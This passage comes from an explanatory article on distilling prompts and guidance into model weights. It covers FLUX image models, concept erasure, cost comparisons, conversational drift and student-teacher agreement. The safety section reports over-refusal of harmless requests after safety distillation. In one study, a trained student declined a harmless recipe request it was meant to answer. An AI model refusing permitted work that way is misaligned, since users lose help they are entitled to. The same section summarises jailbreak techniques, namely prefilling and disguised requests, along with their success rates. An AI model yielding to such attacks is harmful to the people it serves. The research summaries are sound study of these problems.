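Guidance distillation also removes the negative prompt less completely than the theory suggests. Hugging Face's *Flux*, the documentation for a popular software library that runs the model, lists a negative prompt and a second strength setting called "true_cfg_scale", which is 1.0 by default. If the user supplies a negative prompt and raises that setting above 1, the software runs a second pass. This brings back the doubled computation but doesn't quite restore the original method, because both passes already include the guidance trained into the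 weights. The option is also available only to people who run the model themselves or use a service that offers it.

*Flux-dev-de-distill*, by the user nyanko7, describes an attempt to undo the distillation. The aim is to make ordinary two-pass guidance work again by retraining FLUX.1 [dev] to match the original model's outputs at guidance strengths from 1 to 4.

The successor, FLUX.2 [dev], came out in November 2025, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2*. Its developer again used guidance distillation, as stated in the copy of the model card in Unsloth's *FLUX.2 [dev]*. The model's software in Hugging Face's *Flux2* accepts a guidance strength but has no negative prompt setting. The smaller [klein] models followed in January 2026 in two forms. The version distilled to use fewer steps ignores the guidance strength. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* offers an undistilled version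 for uses "where control matters more than speed", which the company says also produces more diverse output. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* lists the newer FLUX.3 Image Klein in base and step-distilled versions too.

Distillation may not be the whole reason that negative prompts are missing. Black Forest Labs' *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, updated in June 2026, answers no, with no exception for the undistilled models. Yet Hugging Face's software for [klein] accepts a negative prompt as numbers that encode the text, and uses empty text if the user supplies none. Black Forest Labs recommends describing what the picture should contain instead, such as an "empty street" rather than "no people". In its prompting guide, it warns that asking for a person without glasses often produces glasses. Our shop could ask for "plain, unmarked leather" to keep logos off its boots,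 but it would need a positive description for each thing it wanted to exclude.

### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure is closer to context distillation, because it turns an instruction to avoid something into a change in the weights. The method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) needs only the concept's name, such as that of an artist, and no training pictures. A frozen copy of the model predicts the noise with the name as its prompt and again with no prompt. The method then combines the two predictions with the sign reversed:

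target = unconditional − η × (conditional − unconditional).

With the earlier predictions of 0.2 and 0.5 and an erasure strength η of 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Training adjusts the model until it outputs −0.1 in a single pass when given the artist's name. A user who later asks for that artist's style gets a picture steered away from it, even though the input contains no negative prompt.

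The formula comes from a target distribution in which the probability of an image x is proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η,

where P(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c. Suppose two images were equally likely before training, but the original model gives one a 90% chance of showing the concept and the other 9%. At η = 1, the first should become ten times less likely than the second.

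The developer must also choose which weights to change. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains, one version of the method trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the image. This version suits suppressing an artist's style, which users normally request by name. The other version trains the remaining layers and suits concepts such as nudity, which the developer wants to suppress regardless of the prompt.

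In both versions, the loss only penalises the wrong output in the cases that training covers. It doesn't require the model to lose what it learned about the concept, so the knowledge could remain in the weights and another prompt could still draw on it. Results from *Obliviate* (2026), which applies negative guidance to models that generate an image token by token, fit the idea that the concept is suppressed by degrees. Raising η generally made the erasure stronger, so weaker settings had evidently left something to suppress. In one model, the gain was especially large on prompts designed to defeat the erasure. Stronger guidance also damaged other images, markedly so in one of the three models.

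Black Forest Labs, which releases its models, doesn't rely on suppression alone either. It fine-tuned the [klein] models to suppress certain concepts and had outside testers try to elicit illegal sexual images with text prompts and uploaded pictures. It reports "high resilience" in the final versions, but still supplies input and output filters and requires users of the larger models to apply filters or manual review. The company doesn't say whether its fine-tuning used negative guidance, so this is evidence about suppressing concepts in general rather than about Gandikota and colleagues' method.

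### Guidance in language models

A developer can apply the guidance formula to a language model's raw token scores by running it with and without a source prompt C. Each token's new probability is then proportional to

P(token | C)^w × P(token)^(1 − w).

In the earlier greeting example, "Bonjour" had a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, and "Hello" had the remaining probability in each case. With w = 2, "Bonjour" gets 0.9² / 0.2 = 4.05 and "Hello" gets 0.1² / 0.8 = 0.0125, so the probability of "Bonjour" rises to 0.997. A student trained to match the new probabilities would follow the instruction more strongly than the prompted model does. Setting w to 1 gives ordinary context distillation.

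The method here closest to image guidance distillation is *ViLFlow* (2026), a vision-language generator that also works by denoising. Its teacher compares predictions made with an image and with the image blanked out, and its student learns to reproduce the guided result in one pass, with w as an input. The guidance strengthens the influence of the image rather than of a written instruction. If a developer used guidance to distil a system prompt, an auditor would need to know both the prompt and w, because the same prompt could produce a mild habit or a nearly absolute one depending on w.

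## What does removing the prompt gain?

Dropping the second pass of a diffusion model roughly halves the work in each step. The saving from distilling a system prompt varies much more, because it depends on the prompt's length, the number of requests and the price of repeated text. Developers also hope for more accurate answers, behaviour that lasts through long conversations, safer models, and instructions that competitors can't copy.

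### Cost

Suppose the online shop's system prompt has grown to 2,000 tokens and its assistant handles a million requests a month. Sending the prompt with every request adds 2 billion input tokens a month. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $8 per million input tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the prompt alone would cost $16,000 a month.

Few busy customers need to pay that much, because providers let them cache the prompt. A language model processes the prompt before the user's question, so the internal values it computes for the prompt don't depend on the question. The provider can store these values and reuse them for later requests. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reading stored text, which brings the $16,000 down to $400. In 2025, it also charged 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store text for five minutes. If that still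 applies, and the shop stores its prompt again every five minutes, storage adds about $170 a month.

The model's answers cost $40 per million tokens. If a typical question is 100 tokens long and a typical answer 200, the monthly bill looks like this:

| | Prompt sent in full | Prompt cached | Prompt distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $16,000 | $570 | $0 |
| Questions | $800 | $800 | $800 |
| Answers | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
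| Total | $24,800 | $9,370 | $8,800 |

Distillation cuts the shop's bill by about 65% compared with sending the prompt in full, but by only 6% compared with caching it. Even the 6% saving depends on the distilled model costing the same per token as the standard one, which a provider may not offer. The saving over caching has also shrunk, because reading cached text cost a tenth of Anthropic's ordinary input price in 2025 and costs a fortieth for Fable 5.2.

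Caching doesn't suit everyone. It requires an exact match, as Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* explains, so a shop that put each customer's name at the top of its prompt would get no match. OpenAI and DeepSeek apply caching automatically, but Google, Anthropic and Amazon leave customers to set it up. A five-minute cache wouldn't help a shop with one request every ten minutes, but that shop has only about 4,300 requests a month, so its prompt costs about $69 a month even at full price.

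Removing the prompt also saves less money on a cheaper model. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that series, to $0.20 per million input tokens in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). At that price, sending the prompt a million times without caching costs $400.

The shop has to weigh this saving against the cost of training, which can be low for small models. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost of training adapters for open models through a commercial service. Teaching three models to mention relevant safety facts cost $1.73 to $17.34 per model and took 6 to 30 hours. In another experiment, training cost about $17 per model and each test run about $5. At Luna's price, the shop would recover the $22 for one training run and one test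 run after 55,000 requests.

But the shop would pay again every time it changed the prompt or moved to a newer model. Somebody would also have to collect the questions and check the results, and their time would probably cost more than the computing. If the manager discovers on a Friday afternoon that the refund limit is wrong, she can correct a prompt before the next customer writes in, but a distilled model might keep giving customers the wrong limit until Saturday evening. For most users of a commercial model, cost is a weak reason to distil. It is a stronger reason for a developer who has a long, stable prompt and must run the model on their own hardware, where no provider's discount applies, although that developer can cache too.

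### Accuracy

Ye and colleagues also tested whether distilled models perform better on their tasks. They took two system prompts that an automatic method had already optimised, one for answering multiple-choice medical questions and one for classifying harmful text such as hate speech. They distilled each prompt into three models, both by ordinary distillation on the teacher's answers and by their on-policy method. The teacher was always a frozen model the same size as the student. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions held back from training.

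| Task | Model | No prompt | Prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety | Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Medical | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

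Every distilled model beat its prompted counterpart, probably in part because distillation also gave it practice on the task. The first row has the most striking result but is the least typical, because the prompt raised that model's accuracy by almost 39 points, compared with about 4 or 5 for the other two models on the same task. Ordinary distillation beat on-policy training by a single question in that row, which is no reason to prefer it, since chance alone can easily move a score by 3 points on a 500-question test. On-policy training did better in the other five rows, though sometimes by only a point or two.

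These results are good evidence for training, but they don't show that removing the prompt helps. Ye and colleagues didn't test a model trained on the same medical questions with the prompt left in place. Their experiments with models of different sizes make a better case for distillation itself. Giving a smaller model a prompt containing an 8-billion-weight model's lessons from mathematics problems could make it perform worse. When the larger model kept the lessons in its own prompt and acted as the teacher, the smaller models improved. A weak model can apparently learn from a stronger one that has the lessons, even when it can't use them well in its own prompt.

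Training a behaviour into a model's weights can damage its other abilities, which researchers call forgetting. A prompt does no such damage once it is removed. Ye and colleagues checked for forgetting with IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions about features such as format and length. A 1.7-billion-weight model scored 67.3% before learning lessons about a maze game. Ordinary distillation lowered that to 65.1%, while on-policy distillation left it at 67.1%. In a second check, they distilled the safety prompt into a 3-billion-weight model and tested it on medicine. The on-policy student roughly kept its original medical score and finished about 4 points above the student trained the ordinary way. On-policy training seems to cause little forgetting, at least over runs of 50 steps and on the abilities the team tested.

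### Long conversations

A model can also stop following a prompted instruction as a conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured this by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French" for one and an instruction to be joyful for the other. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a program checked whether the answer still followed the instruction. They wrote 100 system prompts with matching checks and ran 200 conversations with random pairs of these prompts.

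Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, drifted significantly within the eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instruction, which it had never been given and could only pick up from how that chatbot wrote. Similarly, our shop's assistant might start a conversation in French and slide into English because the customer keeps writing in English.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to its prompt was weakening. Before producing each token, every attention component in the model spreads a total weight of 1 over all the earlier tokens. If it spread the weight evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens of conversation and 2.5% after 4,000. But in one component of a smaller Llama 2 model, the prompt's share stayed nearly level while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply at the next turn. The researchers said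 that the two effects coincided, not that one had been proven to cause the other.

Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention, π, to a power k between 0 and 1 and scales down the attention on everything else. With k = 0.5, a prompt that had 4% of the attention gets 20%, because the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. It worked best early in a conversation. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better later on, but added a lot of text. Classifier-free guidance, the method borrowed from image generators, was very effective in the first round but less so in longer conversations. All three lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test when the researchers applied them more strongly.

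Meta had already tried to train the problem away. *Llama 2* (2023) describes Ghost Attention, a relative of context distillation, which works as follows:

1. Take a conversation and attach an instruction, such as "act as Napoleon", to every one of the user's messages.
2. Have the model write answers with all those reminders in place.
3. Delete the instruction everywhere except in the first message.
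4. Train the model to give the same final answer, ignoring its earlier answers when computing the loss.

The model learns to behave as though someone were still reminding it. Human testers asked the ordinary model and the one trained with Ghost Attention about a hobby or persona set at the start of the conversation. The ordinary model always answered correctly at the second turn, but only 10% of the time at the fourth and never at the sixth. The trained model still answered correctly every time at turn 20. The testers tried only hobbies and public figures, but the trained model also followed some instructions that the training hadn't covered, such as answering in haiku.

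Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, and current ones handle far longer conversations, but the problem remains. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study from the same year by Robinette and colleagues, who found that models of several designs follow instructions less well as conversations grow. Not all apparent drift is a failure of memory. In the *Drift No More?* (2025) test, the first message asks for three formal bullet points, and later ones ask for a more conversational style and a personal anecdote. A model that becomes less formal in that test may retain the first request but give more weight to the latest one.

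In principle, distillation avoids fading, because the weights are the same at turn 50 as at turn 1. But the conversation still influences the model. If a customer has written 30 messages in English, the model is more likely to reply in English, with or without a prompt telling it to use another language. A student trained only on single questions and answers has had no practice at resisting that influence. Ghost Attention is weaker support for removing the prompt than it might seem, because it leaves the instruction in the first message and trains the model to keep obeying it. A developer can use it to get lasting behaviour and still have a readable prompt.

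### Safety

*Llama 2* also describes an early use of context distillation for safety. Meta's researchers distilled instructions such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", using risky requests as the queries. For some requests, they used a more specific prompt that named the type of risk and explained how to respond. When asked for a guide to convincing people that the moon landing was fake, the model gave a general refusal with the general instruction but discussed evidence and fact-checking with the specific one. The specific prompts also got higher scores from Meta's automatic safety judge.

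On harmless requests, the distilled caution made answers worse and led to more unnecessary refusals, so the team applied the method only to risky ones. Even there, it could turn a good answer into a vague one full of stock warnings, so the team used the safety judge to compare the original and distilled answers to each request and kept the distilled one only when it scored higher. An auditor would therefore need the judge's decisions as well as the safety prompts.

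Two methods published in May 2026 try to get the safety without the side effects. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher and gives it one of two hidden instructions, which encourage refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. The student trains on-policy with a loss that weights forward and reverse KL equally.

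Fu and colleagues chose the refusal instruction from 30 candidates by measuring each one's "teacher flip rate", the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests, and an instruction makes it refuse 45 of those 60, the flip rate is 45%. In a check on three models, instructions with higher flip rates always produced safer students, although they tried only three per model. This lets a developer compare source prompts with little compute before training.

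The researchers compared their students with models trained on fixed answers that those models had also generated themselves. Each cell below gives the result before training, after training on fixed answers, and after on-policy training.

| Model | Harmful answers, % | Harmless requests refused, % | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
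| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.2 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

On-policy training was better than training on fixed answers in most respects, but all five models refused more harmless requests than before. The worst was the 1.7-billion-weight model, which refused about one in eight. Reasoning scores also fell in three of the five models, though only slightly in the two R1-Distill models.

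Fu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. In one kind, called prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there. On-policy training cut this attack's success rate to zero on two of the models and to at most 3.6% on the others. The researchers plausibly suggest that this is because the safety instruction changes the teacher's probabilities mostly in the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model does or doesn't begin with something like "Sure", and on-policy training concentrates its corrections there.

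It did less well against an attacker that keeps rewording its request in response to the model's answers. In three of the five models, this attack succeeded more often than it did against training on fixed answers. A low average success rate can also understate the risk, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak to work. Human-written jailbreaks worked on the trained 8-billion-weight Qwen model in only 0.7% of attempts, but at least one of the many jailbreaks worked for 98 of the 159 harmful tasks in the test.

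The main comparison leaves out the untrained model with its safety instruction in place, so it isn't clear that any of this required removing a prompt. But unlike a fixed prompt, the method lets the developer give the teacher the right instruction for each request, because the developer knows during training which requests are harmful. Nobody labels the requests once the model is in use, so a developer who relied on prompts would need a separate system to choose between the two instructions.

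The other method, on-policy consistency training, comes from Han and colleagues. It trains a model to respond to one version of a request as it already responds to another. To reduce jailbreaks, the teacher gets a bare harmful request, which it refuses, while the student gets the same request disguised as, say, a scene for a film. Training is again on-policy, but the signal at each position uses only the token that the student wrote:

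ln P_student(token) − ln P_teacher(token).

If the student opens with "Sure" with probability 0.4 and the teacher assigns that word a probability of 0.001, the signal is ln 400, or about 6, and the update makes "Sure" less likely. The researchers use similar pairs to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In those pairs, the student's version of a question includes a remark favouring a wrong answer.

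These pairs reverse context distillation, because the teacher sees less text than the student. An auditor has no source prompt to request and must infer the intended behaviour from the pairs. In the third experiment, the teacher does get extra text. In one example, that text states that children under two shouldn't eat uncut cherry tomatoes, and the request is for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. Without that fact in its input, the trained student warned about choking. It also began by declining to recommend such a recipe, although the teacher had been instructed to answer helpfully and not to refuse to engage.

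Han and colleagues compared on-policy training with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Models adopted a user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 8.1% after on-policy training and 11.2% after fine-tuning. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, both methods cut the attack success rate from between 32% and 38% to almost zero. The researchers then trained a separate model to attack each defended one. It succeeded on 97% of the harmful tasks against the undefended models and on almost none against the on-policy ones. The paper is inconsistent about how often attacks on the fine-tuned models succeeded. The abstract implies an average of 13%, the introduction 87% and the results 5%. The 5% figure fits the rates for individual models, which include 12% and 4%, so the advantage of on-policy training is probably real but modest.

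The two methods differed more in their side effects. After jailbreak training on fixed answers, a 20-billion-weight OpenAI model fell to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. On-policy training preserved a substantial part of its ability. After sycophancy training, the same model lost 15 to 35 points with fixed answers and no more than about 7 with on-policy training. Han and colleagues didn't test programming, long documents or the quality of conversation.

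The possible safety gain depends on the model and the attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested a 4-billion-weight Qwen model that Han and colleagues had also used. In the paper's tests, the model complied with at most 6% of harmful requests from any source before training, which left little to improve. Han and colleagues' jailbreaks had succeeded against the same model 32% of the time.

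A developer can also distil safe behaviour without putting it in the weights. Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, started with a common setup in which a second model checks every answer and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. Adding the second model roughly doubles the memory and computation, which is too much for a phone. They trained a "soft prompt" to reproduce the combined system's behaviour. The soft prompt is about 100 lists of numbers that the model processes before the user's message as if they were words.

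The soft prompt added less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation, and models gave safer answers with it than with a LoRA adapter trained for the same purpose. But the researchers limited the adapter to the same number of trainable values as the soft prompt, and a larger one might have done better. All four models were small, with between 1 and 3 billion weights. Still, the result suggests that safety training doesn't have to change the model's weights. Like the compressed prompts of Mu and colleagues, a soft prompt can be removed, but people can't read it.

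### Confidentiality

A company that has spent months refining a prompt may not want competitors to copy it. While the prompt is part of the model's input, a user may be able to get the model to repeat it word for word. Distillation removes the prompt from the input, so it can't be copied from there, but its content may still be recoverable from the model. The training can even cause a leak if one of the collected questions was "What are your instructions?" and the teacher answered by quoting them.

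Users can infer much of a prompt from the behaviour it produces. Anyone can find the shop's refund limit by asking about purchases made 29, 30 and 31 days ago. Keeping the prompt secret therefore protects its wording and less obvious instructions better than the rules customers run into. Companies such as xAI and Anthropic, which publish the system prompts of some of their assistants, would gain nothing by hiding those prompts. For other companies, distillation hides the text from both competitors and outside auditors, unless the company keeps a copy and is willing to show it.

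## Does the distilled model behave as the prompted model did?

A distilled model usually scores about as well as the prompted one, but it often gives different answers. Training makes it imitate the prompted model only on the developer's queries, and even there the match is not exact. Whether the two models agree on other queries has to be tested.

A student model can differ from its teacher even when it has the capacity to match it perfectly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that the predictions of such students were very different from their teachers' in image classification. In one experiment, the teacher and student were the same type of network, and adding artificial training images brought the student closer to the teacher but lowered the student's test accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between student and teacher was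 always below 100%. In those experiments both models had the same input, whereas in context distillation the student does not receive the prompt.

Testing can put an upper limit on how often the two models disagree, but it can't show that they never do. If our online shop puts 300 randomly chosen customer questions to both models and finds no difference that matters, it can be about 95% confident that such differences affect fewer than 1% of questions. At a million requests a month, that still allows almost 10,000 wrong answers a month. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of question customers were already asking.

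### Measuring the match

The simplest test is to compare the two models' scores on a task, but it is also the weakest. Two models that each get 90 of 100 refund questions right may have no errors in common, in which case one is right and the other wrong on 20 of the questions.

A developer can instead compare the probabilities that the two models give each token, using the KL divergence or the total variation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

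TV = ½ Σ | P(token) − Q(token) |.

Small differences in probability can change a decision. Suppose the prompted model gives "No" a probability of 0.51 and "Yes" 0.49, and the student reverses them. The KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, but the most likely answer has changed. If the prompted model instead gives "No" 0.99 and the student gives it 0.6, the KL divergence is much larger, at 0.46 nats, but the most likely answer is the same. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. The share of positions at which the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation (the median ratio was 1.05). The conversion from KL to this share varied fourfold between models and texts, so a KL of 0.05 in one developer's report may mean many more changed decisions than the same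 figure in another's. Felicio's copies had not been trained to behave differently, so the ratio near 1 may not hold for distilled models.

A sufficiently low KL does guarantee similar behaviour. As Wang and colleagues note, the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, can differ between two distributions by at most √(KL / 2). If the KL over the whole answer is 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points. But KL adds up over tokens, so an average of 0.02 nats per token comes to 2 nats over a 100-token answer. The limit is then 100 percentage points, which any two distributions satisfy.

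The most direct test is to ask both models the same questions and count how often their answers match. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) argued for this measure using results from compressed models, whose answers changed from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. If the models choose their words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, the prompted model's own answers will sometimes differ between two runs. The benchmark should then be how often the answers from those two runs match.

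Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, took all these measurements on a small model with half a billion weights. The prompt contained 16 examples of a simple task, such as turning a country into its capital. Context distillation was one of several training methods they compared. These are the percentages of correct answers:

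| Task | Prompted | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Capitals | 97.0 | 88.3 |
| Past tense | 93.8 | 91.9 |
| English to French | 86.8 | 79.1 |
| Doubling a number | 80.6 | 99.3 |
| Adding 7 | 83.9 | 79.2 |
| Average | 89.3 | 88.0 |

The averages are close only because a large gain on doubling offsets losses everywhere else. The fine-tuned models gave the same output as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of test items. When the prompted model was wrong, they repeated its wrong answer only 13% to 18% of the time. A list of the prompted model's mistakes would therefore have been little help to an auditor looking for the fine-tuned models' mistakes.

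The gap between the models widened when the researchers rephrased the "Input/Output" format as a question and answer. The prompted model still got 89% right, but one of the fine-tuned models, trained directly on the examples rather than by context distillation, fell to 48%.

### Prompt Baking

The most encouraging early results came from Bhargava and colleagues in 2024. They trained adapters for Meta's Llama 3 on text written by the prompted model, often in as little as five minutes. When the prompts contained worked examples, the trained models scored within 1.4 points of the prompted model on each of six benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and common sense, averaged over three training runs. When the prompts gave instructions about style or format, the trained models came within 8% of the prompted model on questions held back from training.

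Facts transferred less well. The team distilled a news item about the arrest of Telegram's founder and asked 20 questions about the arrest and his later release. The student got 55% right, compared with 65% for the model with the news item in its prompt, a difference of only two answers. The model without the item got 5%. After a second item about his release, the student got 77.5% and the prompted model 80%.

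Stopping the training early worked better for tone than for facts. With the instruction to be "always sad", the answers grew steadily more negative during training, and a partly trained model wrote moderately sad text rather than alternating between cheerful and miserable text. When news was only partly distilled, the model sometimes invented related information, and a fact such as a 30-day refund limit has no obvious intermediate version.

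The most surprising result was that the student, when given the prompt again, scored higher than the original prompted model on three of the six benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it beat Meta's published score of 79.6% by 1.4 points. The researchers then repeatedly distilled the prompt into a model that already contained it, and accuracy on instruction-following tasks rose 15% to 40% above that of the original prompted model. The strength of the behaviour then depends on the number of rounds as well as the prompt, so an auditor who has only the prompt can't predict it.

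### When the prompt comes back

Wang and colleagues (2026) also put the prompt back, and their results were much worse. Their main measure is harm, the share of the student's correct answers that become wrong when the prompt is put back. The table shows seven of their 14 combinations of model and task. FrozenLake is a game in which the player must cross a grid without falling into holes.

| Task and model | Original, no prompt | Original, prompt | Student, no prompt | Student, prompt | Harm |
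|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 60.8 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 |

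Accuracy fell in 8 of the 14 combinations. It fell by 9.5 to 18.2 points in four of them and by no more than about 2 points in the other four, which could be chance on tests of 500 questions. In some of the remaining six combinations, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully learned what was in it.

This happens because the loss constrains the student only when the prompt is absent, but training also changes the weights that process the prompt. The original model behaved as desired when given the prompt, but there is no reason to expect the student to do the same.

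The mathematics row shows why overall accuracy isn't enough. The student scored almost the same with and without the prompt, yet about 10% of its answers went from right to wrong and about 10% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the researchers sampled the answers at random. Chance also affects the game results, including the highest harm rate in the table. With the prompt, the 4-billion-weight student lost 41.2% of the FrozenLake games it had won without it. That is not far below the 47.4% we would expect if its results with and without the prompt were unrelated, since it lost 47.4% of all its FrozenLake games with the prompt. The 11-point fall in its win rate is better evidence of damage. The evidence from Sokoban is clearer, because the student won fewer games with the prompt, and nearly all of those were games it also won without it.

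Extra text can also disturb undistilled models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words in front of test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. After a correction for random sampling, it fell by 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and rose on others. Shorter texts tended to have smaller effects, and most system prompts are far shorter than 10,000 tokens. Still, some of the harm Wang and colleagues measured might have occurred with any added text. They don't report a harm rate for the original model and didn't test an unrelated prompt of the same length.

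The proposed remedy, no-context anchoring, adds the second loss term described earlier, which trains the student to give the same answers with the prompt as without it. It reduced harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. The share of questions that the student got right both with and without the prompt rose by 5.3 points. Anchoring works less well when the prompt is still useful. With the prompt, the smaller FrozenLake student won 86.5% of its games after ordinary distillation but only 70.1% after anchoring, because the extra term trained it to ignore the prompt's good advice.

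### Why the two studies disagree

Different comparisons explain only a small part of the disagreement. Bhargava and colleagues compared the student given the prompt to the original model given the prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues mainly compared the student with itself. Even by the first comparison, Wang and colleagues' students did worse than the original prompted model in 10 of the 14 combinations.

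The training also differed in several ways. Bhargava and colleagues trained small adapters on text written by the teacher, while Wang and colleagues trained all the weights on text written by the student itself. Bhargava's benchmark prompts consisted of worked examples, and Wang's contained instructions and hints. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so no one can tell which matters. The amount of training plausibly matters, because in the typical failing run the gap between the student's scores with and without the prompt widened as training went on.

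The studies may also disagree less than they appear to. Bhargava and colleagues published only overall scores after restoring the prompt, so their student models may have lost some correct answers and gained more. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The safest conclusion is that restoring a prompt can help or harm, so a developer has to test the effect on each model.

### Changes nobody asked for

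A student may match its teacher on the intended task and still change elsewhere. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 adapters for the same 7-billion-weight model to see what determines these changes. For each question, the teacher received one of three types of extra text: a worked solution, feedback on an earlier attempt, or a rewording of the question. The text came from one of three sources: a larger model, the model itself with a check for correct answers, or the model itself without that check. The researchers repeated all nine combinations for logic puzzles, questions needing several facts, and hard mathematics.

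The type of text affected the student's distance from the original model more than the writer did. Measured by KL per token, this distance typically varied over a sevenfold range when the type of text changed and a 1.4-fold range when the writer changed. Measured over whole answers, the ranges were 2.8-fold and 1.25-fold, respectively.

Training is meant to change the model, so distance from the original isn't a fault in itself, but other tests show side effects. The worst case was an adapter trained on the larger model's feedback about mathematics. It made no measurable gain in mathematics, while its score for following instructions about format fell by 8.3 points and its programming score by 6.1. A developer who checked only MMLU, a test of general knowledge, would have missed this damage, because no adapter changed that score by more than 0.21 points.

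On the logic puzzles, teachers that had worked solutions in their input trained students to answer in about five tokens, with no working. Accuracy rose by as much as 49.5 points from 42.4%. The students probably learned to answer at once because a model that already has the solution can do so. An auditor who read those worked solutions, which were several hundred words of careful deduction, would have expected the students to write something similar.

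No single measure captured these changes, because task accuracy, performance on other tests and KL each ranked the adapters differently. Even KL gave different results per token and per answer. A five-token answer at 4.1 nats per token adds up to about 20 nats, while a 553-token answer at 0.09 adds up to about 40. Davion and Rui trained each adapter only once. Their extra text was different for every question, so they didn't test a fixed instruction like the shop's. Wang and colleagues did see a similar side effect with a fixed medical prompt, which left the model trained on it substantially worse at classifying harmful text.

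The text given to the teacher can also change which problems a student solves without changing its score much. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers given full solutions with teachers given short hints. On a set of logic puzzles, the smallest student scored 0.7 points lower overall when trained with hints than with full solutions, but it solved 18% of the puzzles that the full-solution student failed. The KL divergence between teacher and student before training didn't predict which students would do best.

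### Students that outscore their teachers

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would get the same score, so the students that beat their prompted teachers in Ye and colleagues' tests must have answered some questions differently. The largest gap was in classifying harmful text, where the teacher scored 69.5% and the student 83.1%, which means they differed on at least 68 of the 500 questions.

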